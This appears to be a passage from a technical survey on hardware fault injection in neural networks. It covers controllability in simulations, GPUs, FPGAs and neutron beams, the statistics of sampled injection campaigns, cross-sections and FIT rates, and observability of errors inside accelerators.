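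When faults were spread over the full design, only one of 5,908 runs passed. The mean time to failure was 44.1 microseconds, which corresponds to about 24 faults. The researchers measured this with monitors placed between the stages, which report a deadlock when a data stream is inactive for more than two microseconds. The design's existing checks covered only the network block and the final output, and they detected failures later, at a mean of 110.4 microseconds.

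Control over where faults occurred also helped to interpret the failures. When Sotiropoulos and colleagues injected faults only into cluster selection at the full rate, 33% of the runs appeared as deadlocks at the network's output, because a stalled stage blocks the one before it. Anyone with only the monitors' reports would have blamed the network, but the researchers knew the faults were in cluster selection because they had chosen that location.

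The study shows that a software tool cannot reach a large class of serious failures, but it does not show what share of all harmful faults they make up. It did not count wrong results from the network, and it included no software-level campaign for comparison. The fault rate was several orders of magnitude higher than at the detector, so some failures may have needed several faults together. The researchers also treated all signals as equally likely to be hit, an assumption they could have avoided only with beam measurements. The comparison between parts of the design is therefore more reliable than the absolute times.

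### Finding a number on a real chip

In platform-based injection, the experimenter has to find the intended number on a chip whose instructions a compiler has chosen, a difficulty that simulations largely avoid. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, built a GPU fault injector that gives very fine control. A GPU contains many multiprocessors, each running groups of threads in parallel, and a program run on it is called a kernel. The user chooses the multiprocessor, the thread's position in its group, the kernel, the instruction, the register and the bits. The injector flips the chosen bits in the instruction's input register just before the instruction executes and restores them just afterwards. The training script determines when the faults begin, how often they occur and how long they last.

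All of this is control over machine instructions, so to produce the intended fault, the experimenter would have to know which instruction in which thread computes row 10, column 12 of channel 5. The PyTorch model does not contain this information. Libraries and compilers choose a kernel for each layer, divide the work among threads and sometimes merge neighbouring layers. When layers are merged, the intended number may never exist in memory in the form the model defines. A different GPU or a new library version can change how the work is divided. According to Ruospo and colleagues, a model written in C or C++ has a more direct path to the hardware, so errors injected into it can be closer to the faults they represent.

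In a language model with 60 million parameters, Altenbernd and colleagues found five matrix-multiplication kernels in the forward pass, which computes the output, and ten in the backward pass, which computes the corrections to the weights. They could target each kernel separately, but a kernel's role was not always obvious. Faults in one forward kernel produced very large attention scores, the numbers the model uses to weigh words against each other. The researchers write that this kernel "appears to be responsible" for computing these scores.

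The injector's precision was still useful because it separated cases that random injection over the whole program would have mixed together. Flipping one bit position at a time showed that only exponent bits had a measurable effect on training. Targeting one kernel at a time showed that extreme gradients occurred only with faults in the backward pass. In those cases, the size of the gradient rose from its normal value of about 2 to between 100 and 10^19, and sometimes to infinity. These experiments used a single GPU, one random seed and fault rates far above those in real training systems, so they show where training is sensitive, not how often it would fail.

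Other GPU tools rely more on random selection. NVBitFI, which many studies use or extend, first runs the program to list possible injection sites and then picks an instruction at random. *MPGemmFI* (2023) adds the option of targeting matrix multiplications. NVBitFI does let users choose the type of error. *Reliability Assessment of Neural Networks in GPUs* (2022) lists a single bit flip, two adjacent flips, a random value and all zeros. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) extends the tool to corrupt one result in every thread of a group at once. However, NVBitFI can inject these errors only into values that are visible to the GPU's instructions, so it cannot target the circuits that schedule the threads.

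The same fault name can also refer to different sets of locations. *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening* (2024) examines stuck-at faults in two ways. One campaign places them at the inputs and outputs of a GPU's arithmetic units, for a selected thread on a selected multiprocessor. The other corrupts the network's parameters directly. Both give the experimenter precise control, but only the first reflects how many computations share one arithmetic unit.

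On an FPGA, the experimenter can address each configuration bit individually, but many of them make no difference to the circuit. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* (Memon, Graczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for an image classifier on one FPGA, the manufacturer's software marked 42.8% of about 31 million configuration bits as essential to the design. More than half of the flips at random positions would therefore not affect the design. Even a flip that affects the circuit cannot produce the intended fault, because it changes the circuit for every number that passes through the affected part until someone reloads the configuration. The experimenter can limit the fault to one image by reloading after one inference, but cannot limit it to one number.

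The "Medium" grade for platforms therefore covers two different levels of control. An experimenter may be able to target an instruction or a configuration bit as exactly as in a simulation, but targeting a particular number in the network depends on how well they can trace it through the compiler.

### What an experimenter can steer in a beam

In a beam experiment, experimenters have some influence over where and when particles arrive, but they cannot trigger a specific fault. They can only keep the device running and wait for it to occur. Even if the intended bit flipped at the intended moment, the output alone would not reveal it.

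Timing is more predictable than the low grade suggests. ChipIR, a British facility that produces neutrons like those in the atmosphere, delivers ten pulses per second. *Evaluation of Xilinx Deep Learning Processing Unit under Neutron Irradiation* (2022) describes each pulse as two 70-nanosecond bunches, 360 nanoseconds apart. The neural-network accelerator in that test ran at 325 megahertz, so each bunch lasted about 23 clock cycles. In principle, an experimenter could synchronise inference with the pulses so that a chosen layer was always running when the neutrons arrived.

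Almost every neutron passes through without effect. At the flux and beam size in that test, about 27 million neutrons crossed the opening in each pulse. *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (Nijsink, Endres Forlin and colleagues, 2026) reports another test at ChipIR, in which 492 bits flipped in a network's weight memory during seven hours and ten minutes, or about one flip for every 500 pulses. The experimenter can know when a flip might occur, but not which pulse will cause it or which bit it will hit.

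A radioactive source allows even less control over when a fault occurs. In the MARS experiments, an electrically controlled shutter protected the chip while the computer started up, but it could only start or stop the exposure, not control when an ion struck.

Shielding could give some control over where faults occur. Arlat and colleagues point out that covering the rest of a chip could confine heavy ions to one block, although they did not do this. It works because a thin layer of material stops heavy ions. Fast neutrons are much harder to stop, so a small cover on part of a chip would make little difference. The same researchers mention that neutron tests require a room with concrete shielding.

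Experimenters can narrow the beam to target a component, but not a particular circuit within it. The beam opening in the test of the Xilinx accelerator was seven centimetres square, much larger than a chip. Even the narrower of the two proton beams used by Memon and colleagues may have hit the memory next to the target chip. Exposing only the memory chip that holds the weights, as in the neutron test in the survey by Ruospo and colleagues, ensures that the faults begin in that memory, but the experimenter still cannot choose the weight, the bit or the kind of fault.

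Nijsink and colleagues restricted the faults less directly. They ran a spiking network on an FPGA that stores its configuration in flash memory, which neutrons rarely disturb, and triplicated the control circuits so that a single fault would not interrupt communication. Most remaining faults would then affect the network itself. However, the experiment used only 3.9% of the weight memory, so only about 19 of the 492 bit flips would have landed in the part it used. The restriction may also have been incomplete. Accuracy suddenly collapsed in two of the six runs, which lasted about four hours each, and the researchers suspect faults outside the weight memory.

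"Low" is therefore a fair grade for control over an individual fault in a beam experiment, but it understates the experimenter's control over which components can fail and how long they are exposed. That control is enough for some questions, such as whether a memory chip needs error correction, which can be answered without choosing which bit fails.

The grade does not apply to every physical source. An experimenter can aim or trigger lasers, electromagnetic pulses and glitches (brief electrical disturbances), which do not fit well into any of the four methods. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, which uses electromagnetic pulses, cites laser experiments on a small processor running a neural network. *Fault Attacks on ML-based Quantum Control and Error Correction* (2025) describes glitches on a microcontroller that runs small networks. The researchers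 measured which clock cycles each layer ran in and confined the glitches to those cycles, so they could compare the layers. This gives a physical method the same control over time as a PyTorch hook, at least at the level of layers.

However, controlling the disturbance does not guarantee control over the fault. On MARS, electromagnetic interference could also affect neighbouring chips, and even forcing a pin did not always cause the same error, because the researchers could not time it exactly to the processor's activity.

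## What control changes in the statistics

Suppose an experimenter flips 10,000 randomly chosen bits in a network's weights, one at a time, and 100 of the flips change a classification. The failure probability is then about 1% per fault. The experiment doesn't measure how often such faults occur, because the experimenter decided how many to inject. In a beam experiment that also ends with 100 wrong classifications, the experimenter may not know how many faults caused them, but does know the fluence, which is the number of particles that crossed each square centimetre during the exposure. The result is therefore expressed as failures per unit of fluence.

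One equation connects the two results:

failures / fluence = (faults / fluence) × (failures / fault)

Controlled injection estimates the probability that a fault causes a failure, for faults drawn from a list the experimenter chose, whereas a beam experiment estimates the failure rate, which also depends on how often the particles cause faults. If a beam experiment produces 100 failures, they could come from 200 faults of which half caused a failure or from 10,000 of which 1% did, and we cannot tell which from the failure count alone.

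### How many injections are enough

A network with one million 32-bit weights has 32 million possible single-bit flips, and injecting all of them is rarely practical. In *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues (2023) injected all 17.2 million stuck-at faults in the weights of ResNet-20, a small image classifier, which took about 37 days. Most experimenters inject a random sample instead. In *Statistical Fault Injection*, Leveugle, Calvez and colleagues (2009) criticised earlier work for never quantifying the confidence in such samples and calculated how large a sample has to be.

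Their formula comes from ordinary survey sampling. Suppose a share p of the N faults on the list cause a failure, and the experimenter draws n of them at random, none of them twice. The share of failures in the sample varies from one sample to the next with a standard deviation of

√(p(1−p)/n) × √((N−n)/(N−1))

The left-hand root is the one for n tosses of a biased coin. The right-hand root corrects for the finite list and falls to zero when the sample includes every fault. In large samples the measured share is roughly normally distributed, so it lies within t standard deviations of p in 95% of samples if t = 1.96, and in 99% if t = 2.58. Setting t standard deviations equal to the acceptable margin of error e and solving for n gives

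n = N / (1 + e²(N−1) / (t²p(1−p)))

The experimenter does not know p in advance but can use p = 0.5, which always gives a large enough sample because p(1−p) is largest there. For the 32 million flips and a margin of one percentage point (e = 0.01), t²p(1−p) is 0.9604 at 95% confidence and e²(N−1) is about 3,200, so the formula gives 32,000,000 / (1 + 3,332), or about 9,600 injections. At 99% confidence it gives about 16,600.

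When the number of possible faults, N, is already large, increasing it hardly affects the number of injections needed, n. At 99% confidence, ResNet-20 needs 16,625 injections, and MobileNetV2, with eight times as many possible faults, needs 16,639. For transient faults, N also has to include every moment at which a fault could occur. This makes N much larger but barely changes n, provided the experimenter can also draw the moments at random.

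A margin of one percentage point is wide when critical faults are rare. In the complete campaign on ResNet-20, 1.16% of the faults were critical, meaning that they led to wrong predictions. With a one-point margin, an estimate of 1.16% gives a range from 0.16% to 2.16%, which is more than tenfold. The actual margin with 16,625 injections would be about 0.2 points, because the one-point figure assumes p = 50%, and p(1−p) is far smaller at 1%.

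Ruospo, Sonza Reorda and colleagues, in *An Effective Iterative Statistical Fault Injection Methodology for Deep Neural Networks*, use this by starting with a small sample and recalculating the margin of error as they add injections. In one example, 670 injections gave a failure rate of 1.32% with a margin of 1.14 points, and another 206 brought the margin just below one point. For a margin of 0.1 points, their method needed about 70,000 injections on average, against 1.5 million with p fixed at 0.5. A margin of 0.01 points still required 5.3 million injections, almost a third of the fault list.

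Recalculating the margin from the measured rate is unreliable when failures are very rare. If a sample contains no failures, the calculated margin is zero, although the true rate may not be. In that case, a standard rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the true rate at three divided by the number of injections, at 95% confidence. After 670 injections without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 0.45%.

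### What the percentage refers to

The confidence level covers only sampling error, not the choice of the list, which can change the percentage just as much.

For example, the 1.16% failure rate for ResNet-20 comes from a list with two faults for every bit of every weight, stuck-at-0 and stuck-at-1. Weights do not change during inference, so one of the two always matches the stored bit and has no effect. Removing these harmless faults would halve the list and double the failure rate to 2.32%, with no change in the network or the hardware.

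Experimenters also shorten the list of possible faults to save time. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) describes a campaign that flipped only the sign and exponent bits, nine of the 32. If flips in the other 23 bits are harmless, this choice multiplies the failure percentage by 32/9, or about 3.6. Testing only those nine bits is a reasonable way to compare protection schemes, but anyone who later multiplies the percentage by a fault rate has to count only the faults in those bits.

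The same campaign shows how n can be miscounted. The researchers ran 500 sets of weight faults on 1,000 images each, which gave 500,000 inferences but only 500 independent draws from the list of faults. A margin of error calculated with n = 500,000 would be far too narrow. For activation faults, they drew new faults for each of 100,000 inferences.

### When a few bits cause most failures

Uniform sampling gives a sound estimate of the overall failure rate even if some faults are much more dangerous than others, because each random draw has the average probability of causing a failure. But the same sample may include too few faults from some layers or bits to compare them reliably. Of the 16,625 injections for ResNet-20, only 27 fall in the first layer. If 1% of that layer's faults were critical, about three-quarters of samples that size would include none of the critical ones.

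Failure rates differ widely between bits. In ResNet-20, no fault in the lowest 20 bits of a weight caused a wrong prediction, yet a uniform sample puts 62% of its injections there. Only bit 30, the top exponent bit, had a failure rate well above zero. One fault in 32 affects that bit, so an overall failure rate of 1.16% is compatible with a rate of up to 37% for bit 30. A designer who saw only the average would not know that protecting one bit in each weight could prevent most of the failures.

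Stratified sampling addresses this by dividing the list into groups, or strata, and sampling each separately. Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues compared several ways of doing so on ResNet-20, aiming for a margin of error of one percentage point at 99% confidence.

| Sampling plan | Faults injected | Share of the list | Average margin per layer, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample for the whole network | 16,625 | 0.1% | 1.57 |
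| One sample per layer | 307,650 | 1.8% | 0.19 |
| One per bit position in each layer, p = 0.5 | 4,885,760 | 28.4% | 0.06 |
| One per bit position in each layer, p estimated | 207,837 | 1.2% | 0.08 |

Sampling every bit position with p = 0.5 requires many fault injections because many strata are small. The first layer has 432 weights, so each bit position has only 864 stuck-at faults, and the formula gives a sample size of 821.

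The last plan in the table needs fewer injections because it estimates p before any injection. For each bit position, Ruospo and colleagues calculated the average change a flip makes to the weights and scaled the result to a value between 0 and 0.5. A bit whose flips barely change the weights gets a small p and so few injections. This relies on the assumption that larger numerical changes do more harm. The complete campaigns on ResNet-20 and MobileNetV2 supported that assumption, but both networks used 32-bit floats and classified the same set of small photographs.

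### Sampling by value

The size of the change depends on both the bit position and the stored value, so *TreeFI* further divides each layer's list by the value that the fault hits.

The method begins with a fault-free run that records how often each value occurs in a layer. For every bit position, a regression tree, an algorithm that splits a range where the outcome changes most, then cuts the values into intervals. Within an interval, flipping the bit changes the values by similar amounts. The trees produced at most about 15 intervals per layer and bit. Each interval k receives a risk score between 0 and 1:

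r_k = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(d_k − β)))

Here d_k is the average logarithm of the change a flip causes, and s sets how steeply the score rises. The threshold β is the logarithm of the product of γ and the layer's largest fault-free value. With γ = 10, the score reaches 0.5 when a flip typically changes a value by ten times that largest fault-free value.

The number of injections in an interval is proportional to

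W_k √(r_k(1−r_k))

where W_k is the share of the layer's values that fall in the interval. Common intervals with an uncertain outcome get the most injections. Intervals where a flip almost certainly does nothing, or almost certainly causes a failure, need only a few. The failure rate for the layer and bit is then the sum of W_k p̂_k, where p̂_k is the share of injections in interval k that changed the predicted class.

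The researchers tested this on activations in ResNet8, a network small enough for a complete campaign of 9.4 million injections. TreeFI needed 34,934 injections and 28 minutes. A method that estimated p for each bit, without considering values, needed 740,354 injections and more than seven hours, and an iterative method needed 979,021 injections. All three stayed within the target margin of one point on average, and TreeFI came closest to the complete results in the most vulnerable layers. Across five networks, TreeFI used 44.9 times fewer injections for activations than the method without value intervals, and up to 72.1 times fewer. For weights, which vary less, it used 11.2 times fewer on average.

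Some of the accuracy came from weighting the results by W_k rather than from the trees. Applying the same weights to the older method's results on a larger network, DeiT-Tiny, made the two estimates match. Researchers could correct the results of older campaigns this way without running new injections.

A poor risk score mainly wastes injections, because the weights W_k keep the estimate correct on average as long as every interval receives some injections. But a score that rises too steeply can leave intervals almost untested. Of 88 combinations of settings on ResNet8, all those with a gentle slope (s of 3 or less) met the one-point target, while most with a very steep slope missed it. TreeFI has been tried only on single flips in 32-bit floats, and its results could be compared with a complete campaign only on ResNet8.

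### Drawing dangerous faults more often

Importance sampling draws individual faults with unequal probabilities. *ISimDL* (Colucci, Steininger and Shafique, 2023) uses gradients, which measure how strongly the network's output responds to a small change in a weight or activation. It extends the calculation to single bits and draws faults in proportion to the result. With fewer than 100 faults, the share of critical faults in the sample was up to 15 times as high as under uniform sampling.

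This suits someone searching for dangerous faults, for example to train a network to tolerate them, which is one of the uses Colucci and colleagues demonstrate. The share of critical faults in such a sample is not a failure rate, though. To recover the rate for a uniform list of N faults, the experimenter has to weight each result:

p̂ = (1/n) Σ_j y_j / (N q_j)

where y_j is 1 if the jth injected fault caused a failure and 0 otherwise, and q_j is the probability of drawing that fault. A fault that is 15 times as likely to be drawn as under uniform sampling counts for one-fifteenth. The correction works only if every critical fault has some chance of selection. ISimDL therefore has a useful option to mix in uniformly drawn faults, since a gradient describes small changes and an exponent flip is rarely small.

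Schirmeier, Borchert and Spinczyk (2015) explain in *Avoiding Pitfalls in Fault-Injection Based Comparison of Program Susceptibility to Soft Errors* that experimenters must also weight their results when they skip redundant injections. A flip in a memory cell has the same effect at any moment between a write and the next read, so one injection can represent the whole interval. More natural faults occur in a long interval than in a short one, so its result must count for more. In one small test program, 54% of faults appeared harmless without this weighting and 87% with it.

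All these methods depend on control. In software, an experimenter can inject a thousand faults into bit 30 and ten into the lowest bit. A beam strikes both bits equally often if their memory cells are alike, so the experimenter has to wait longer to see more flips in bit 30.

### From flipped bits to a cross-section

Beam experimenters divide the number of events k by the fluence Φ to obtain the cross-section:

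σ = k / Φ

Fluence is the number of particles per square centimetre, so the cross-section is an area. It is like the area of a small target that causes an event whenever a particle hits it. The event can be a flipped bit, a crash or a wrong classification, and each has its own cross-section.

Vast numbers of particles cross the chip, and each has a tiny chance of causing an event, so the number of events, k, follows a Poisson distribution. Its standard deviation is about √k, which makes the relative uncertainty about 1/√k. An experimenter needs about 100 events for an uncertainty of 10% and 10,000 for 1%.

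In the ChipIR test of a spiking network, Nijsink and colleagues counted 492 flipped bits at a fluence of 1.18 × 10¹¹ particles per square centimetre. The cross-section of the weight memory is therefore

σ = 492 / (1.18 × 10¹¹) = 4.17 × 10⁻⁹ cm²

The square root of 492 is about 22, so a 95% interval is 492 ± 43 flips, or a cross-section between 3.8 and 4.5 × 10⁻⁹ cm². Dividing the measured cross-section by the memory's 262,144 bits gives about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ cm² per bit.

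This interval treats every flip as a separate event. If single neutrons sometimes flipped several bits, there were fewer independent events and the true uncertainty is larger. Any error in the measured fluence adds to it. The relative uncertainty is also larger for flips in the part of the memory that the network used, because only about 19 would have landed there, and a count of 19 has a relative standard deviation of 23%.

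### A failure rate at ground level

Multiplying a cross-section by the natural flux, the number of particles per square centimetre per hour, gives the expected number of events per hour. The fluence used to calculate the cross-section must count the same particles as the flux, over the same range of energies, because neutron energies vary widely.

JEDEC, a semiconductor standards body, specifies a commonly used reference neutron flux for New York City. *Possible Atmospheric-like Neutron Beams at CSNS* (2017) gives it as 20 neutrons per square centimetre per hour above one megaelectronvolt (MeV), with 35% between 1 and 10 MeV, which leaves 13 above 10 MeV.

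Nijsink and colleagues give their fluence without an energy threshold, but the threshold was probably 10 MeV. Their fluence over seven hours and ten minutes corresponds to 4.6 million particles per square centimetre per second. Branchini, Fabbri and colleagues (2023), in *Irradiation Tests for Commercial Off-the Shelf Components with Atmospheric-like Neutrons and Heavy-Ions*, give ChipIR's flux above 10 MeV as 5 million. On that assumption, the expected rate for the whole weight memory is

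4.17 × 10⁻⁹ cm² × 13 per cm² per hour = 5.4 × 10⁻⁸ flips per hour

Engineers usually express such rates in FIT (failures in time), the number of events per billion hours. The weight memory has a rate of about 54 FIT, or one flip every 2,100 years.

The beam test thus delivered about a million years of ground-level neutron exposure in one working day. This agrees with *Measurements of neutron fields in a wide energy range using multi-foil activation* (2021), which puts ChipIR's flux at about a billion times the natural flux.

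The calculation also assumes that the beam has the same mix of energies as the atmosphere above 10 MeV, and that slower neutrons either cause few flips or contribute in the same proportion in both places. ChipIR's designers aimed for such a match, but not every beam has one. Among the facilities compared in the CSNS study, neutrons between 1 and 10 MeV make up anywhere from 24% to 92% of those above 1 MeV. Multiplying the same cross-section by the flux above 1 MeV, rather than above 10 MeV, would give 83 FIT instead of 54, an error of more than 50%, compared with a counting uncertainty of 9%.

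### Multiplying the two quantities

A controlled campaign supplies the probability that a fault causes a failure, and a beam test can supply the rate of faults. With flux φ, the failure rate in the field is

failure rate = φ × σ × P(failure | fault)

Schirmeier and colleagues justify a similar product for a single program run. In principle, one has to add up the cases of one fault, two faults and so on. For typical main-memory error rates and a program that runs for one second and uses one megabyte, they put the probability of one bit flip during the run at about 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ and that of two at about 9 × 10⁻²⁷. Several independent faults are so much less likely than one that they can be ignored, so injecting one fault per run is enough.

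The product is wrong if its factors refer to different sets of faults. Suppose a campaign on the 10,240 bits that the spiking network uses found that 10% of flips cause a failure. The 54 FIT apply to all 262,144 bits, of which the network uses 3.9%, so the failure rate is 54 × 3.9% × 10%, or about 0.2 FIT. Leaving out the 3.9% would make the result 26 times too high. Using a fault rate from another kind of memory can cause an even larger error. The weight memory's 54 FIT correspond to about 200 FIT per million bits, more than 3,000 times the average rate that Schirmeier and colleagues use for main memory.

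If a device has several parts with different sensitivities, the product has to be calculated for each part and then added up:

failure rate = φ × Σ_i σ_i P_i(failure | fault)

Suppose 90% of faults strike a memory, where 1% of them cause a failure, and 10% strike control registers, where half of them do. The overall failure probability per fault is 5.9%. An experimenter who injected the same number of faults into each part and averaged the results would report 25.5%.

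A protection scheme can change both the share of faults that cause a failure and the number of opportunities for a fault. Schirmeier and colleagues tested a small operating-system program before and after adding checksums and duplicate data. The number of failures per run rose almost sixfold, even though the share of memory faults that caused a failure fell from 12.9% to 1.2%. The protected program took 32 times as long and used almost twice as much memory, so each run offered 61 times as many opportunities for a fault.

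Per hour of continuous running, however, their figures show the protected program failing about a fifth as often as the original, though it also completes far fewer runs. A beam test would therefore show an improvement if it reported only failures per unit of fluence, but a deterioration if it reported failures per completed run. The same choice of measure arises for a neural network if protection makes each inference slower. Failures per image matter more if the network has a fixed number of images to classify, and failures per hour matter more if it runs continuously.

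Acceleration causes another problem when faults accumulate. In the ChipIR test, about 23 bits flipped during each pass through 6,000 images, roughly one of them in the part of the memory that the network used. At the natural flux, almost no pass would contain a flip. The rate of failures that require two independent flips in the same pass grows with the square of the flux. A beam a billion times as intense as the natural flux therefore makes such failures 10¹⁸ times as frequent, and dividing the measured rate by a billion gives an estimate that is a billion times too high.

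Finally, the product includes only failures that start with a fault on the list. Nijsink and colleagues suspect that faults outside the weight memory caused the sudden losses of accuracy in the ChipIR test. If they are right, a failure rate measured in the beam includes those losses, but a rate calculated from flips in the weight memory leaves them out.

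## Observability: seeing what happens inside

To explain why accuracy suddenly collapsed in the ChipIR test, the researchers would have needed to see what happened inside the chip, which a failure rate does not show. Observability involves knowing both which fault occurred and what effect it had. These are easy to confuse, but experimenters may have either one without the other. For example, they may see an error without knowing which fault caused it.

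### From the winning class to every register

An experimenter can record as little as the winning class, the one with the highest score. More detailed records include all the output scores, the values that each layer passes on, the contents of memory, and the value of every register in every clock cycle.

An example with a single accumulator shows what each record misses. In this example, a 32-bit accumulator in an accelerator like the one Jonckers and colleagues simulated holds 1,024 at the end of a sum. The rounding stage divides this by 16 and limits the result to the range from −128 to 127, which gives 64. ReLU leaves 64 unchanged because it is positive. The pooling unit then keeps the largest of 64 and three neighbouring values, 70, 31 and 12. Each increase of 1 in the pooled value lowers the final score for "forest" by 0.02 and raises the score for "water" by 0.01. The table shows what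 happens if one bit of the accumulator flips just before rounding.

| Flipped bit | Accumulator | After rounding | After pooling | Score for forest | Score for water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1,024 | 64 | 70 | 7.00 | 5.50 |
| 2 | 1,028 | 64 | 70 | 7.00 | 5.50 |
| 5 | 1,056 | 66 | 70 | 7.00 | 5.50 |
| 8 | 1,280 | 80 | 80 | 6.80 | 5.60 |
| 14 | 17,408 | 127 | 127 | 5.86 | 6.07 |

All four flips cause an error in the accumulator, but an experimenter who records only the winning class will notice just the flip of bit 14. Recording the scores also reveals the flip of bit 8. Recording the values before pooling reveals the flip of bit 5 as well, although a tool that treats convolution and pooling as one layer would miss it. Only a record of the registers reveals the flip of bit 2.

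Memory contents are hard to place in this order. A copy of the weight memory would show none of the four flips, because the accumulator is not part of that memory. But it would show a flipped weight that was multiplied by an activation of zero. Such a flip does not change the layer's output for this image but could change the class of the next one. A copy also shows only what is in memory when the experimenter makes it, so it misses any flip that the program has already overwritten.

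Recording only the predicted class can miss nearly all the output errors in a real test. In *Single Event Effects Assessment of UltraScale+ MPSoC Systems under Atmospheric Radiation*, Agiakatsikas, Foutris and colleagues (2023) exposed AMD's Deep Learning Processing Unit, an accelerator that runs on an FPGA, to neutrons at ChipIR while it classified images with ResNet-50. Of 5,985 runs, 2,964 were correct, 89 crashed, 46 gave the wrong class, and 2,886 gave the right class but wrong output values. Checking only the class would have caught 46 of the 2,932 wrong outputs, or 1.6%.

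Whether the other 98.4% matter depends on the application. For one device at 40,000 feet, the researchers estimate a failure every 4 months if every wrong output counts, and every 87 months if only crashes and wrong classes count. The longer estimate applies if the system uses only the class. If another program uses the scores, for example to reject uncertain classifications, some of the "tolerable" errors may matter.

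### What the scores add in a circuit simulation

Jonckers and colleagues recorded the scores in their simulation of the systolic-array pipeline, so they could count the faults that changed the scores but not the class. They found four groups of registers with similar behaviour: the array's 8-bit registers, its 32-bit registers, the 32-bit accumulators, and the registers for rounding, the non-linear function and pooling.

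The highest rate of class changes was ten times lower in LeNet than in the three-layer network on the same digits, while the rates at which faults changed only the scores were slightly lower but of the same order of magnitude. Many errors therefore still reached LeNet's output, which someone who recorded only the class might have missed. Jonckers and colleagues attribute the lower rate of class changes to LeNet's greater redundancy. This protection is less secure than if the errors had disappeared before the output, because it depends on a comfortable margin between the scores.

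Faults in the pooling registers also change the scores much more often than the class. In the smallest array, two rows by two columns, almost 18% of these faults changed LeNet's scores on digits, but hardly any changed the class. A pooling register holds its running maximum for a long time, so a fault is more likely to corrupt it. But the register has only 8 bits, which keeps the error small, and LeNet uses pooling only in its first layers.

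Jonckers and colleagues thus explain vulnerability throughout the pipeline by the two properties that made the accumulator vulnerable, its wide range and long holding time. The 32-bit registers in the array and the accumulators are therefore the first candidates for protection. They suggest detecting errors with a low-overhead hardware check and recomputing the result if necessary.

*RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger* uses an RTL simulation for its observability, but compares only the final outputs of the faulty and golden runs. It identifies the accumulators as vulnerable by injecting faults there, which did not require tracing the errors through the pipeline. Much of what the paper credits to observability therefore comes from controllability. Recording the registers after the accumulator would have tested its explanations more directly, for example by counting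 how many errors disappear at the rounding stage. The paper also notes that its categories do not include hangs and crashes.

### Is the view of a simulated circuit full or medium?

Surveys disagree about how much observability RTL simulation offers. Rech describes it as full, while Ruospo and colleagues rate it only "Medium". Ahmadilivani rates the observability of fault propagation as high for simulation, moderate for injection on physical platforms and low for radiation, but does not rate software-level and hardware-level simulation separately.

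An RTL simulator computes the value of every register, but storing all those values takes a lot of space. AMD's accelerator has 203,901 flip-flops, and nearly all of it runs at 325 megahertz. Recording one bit per flip-flop per clock cycle would produce about 8.3 terabytes for each second of operation, or 83 gigabytes for ten milliseconds. A campaign of 9,600 injections, each lasting ten milliseconds, would produce about 800 terabytes.

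Experimenters can avoid most of this by storing only the values that change, following a few selected signals, or rerunning the interesting injections with more detailed recording. The disagreement is therefore mostly about the effort needed to record and interpret signals, and a survey would do better to grade that effort separately from access to signals.

Choosing the wrong signals to observe can distort the results, even when every signal is accessible. Sotiropoulos and colleagues analysed their simulations of the Belle II trigger twice, first with the design's existing checks and then with the monitors between the stages. The table shows the mean time to failure in microseconds when every part received faults at the same rate.

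| Part of the design | Existing checks | With monitors between stages |
|---|---|---|
| Input preparation | 142.0 | 30.3 |
| Neural network | 102.6 | 46.8 |
| Cluster selection | 147.5 | 59.5 |
| Transmission | 108.8 | 108.8 |

With the existing checks, the network seemed the most sensitive part and input preparation the third most sensitive. With the monitors, input preparation ranked first, and its measured time to failure fell by 78.7%. The monitors also showed that most of the apparent timeouts in input preparation and the network were deadlocks that the existing checks had not recognised.

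Sotiropoulos and colleagues explain why internal monitors matter more for stalls than for wrong numbers. A wrong number inside the design does no harm unless it reaches the output, so the output is the right place to check for it. A stalled stage has already failed, but a check at the output may detect the stall only much later, and the delay then counts as survival time. No monitor follows the transmission block, so its measured survival time still includes this delay, and the block may be more sensitive than it appears.

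Even with these monitors, the researchers could not easily tell which of the many faults in a run had caused the failure. This was one reason they injected faults into one part at a time.

Simulation time also affects how much of the hardware experimenters simulate. Tonetto and colleagues criticise an earlier RTL method as slow because it simulates whole convolution channels. Their tool saves time by simulating a single tile, but leaves out the circuits outside the array.

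Detailed simulation requires the circuit description, which the experimenter may not have. According to *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026), the internal designs of the latest GPUs are usually not public, so detailed simulations are limited to older GPUs. RTL simulation can therefore fairly be said to offer "full observability" for an open accelerator, but not for a commercial GPU.

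### What experimenters can read on GPUs and FPGAs

On a GPU, experimenters can follow the program's instructions but not the circuits that carry them out. Altenbernd and colleagues built their injector on NVBit, a framework that inserts code before or after chosen instructions in a running program. This code can read and change the registers that the instructions use. An error inside an arithmetic unit becomes visible only when it reaches one of these registers. Altenbernd and colleagues accepted this limit because simulating the circuits would have been too slow for training a language model.

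Tools that provide even this partial view need updating as hardware and software change. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) describes an injector for Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, which its developers wrote because NVBitFI did not work with their newer driver. It flips a bit in the register where a matrix instruction stores its integer sum. Instruction codes differ between GPU generations, so the developers disassembled a real program to confirm that the tool changed the intended register. Without such a check, an experimenter may not know whether the tool injected the fault they requested.

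An FPGA is easier to observe because experimenters can add monitors to the circuit. Agiakatsikas and colleagues describe several ways to detect errors in AMD chips that combine an FPGA with processors. A built-in scanner can find and repair flipped configuration bits. Experimenters can also fill the FPGA's memory blocks with a known pattern and look for changes, but a block holding a test pattern cannot also hold the network's data. The processors report errors in their caches, and Linux logs these errors.

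During the ResNet-50 test, the logs recorded 390 flipped bits in the caches and related memories. One of the four processor cores reported more flips than the others in the shared second-level cache, and the researchers assume that Linux was using that core more. If so, the logs show which memory the software was using as well as which memory the neutrons hit.

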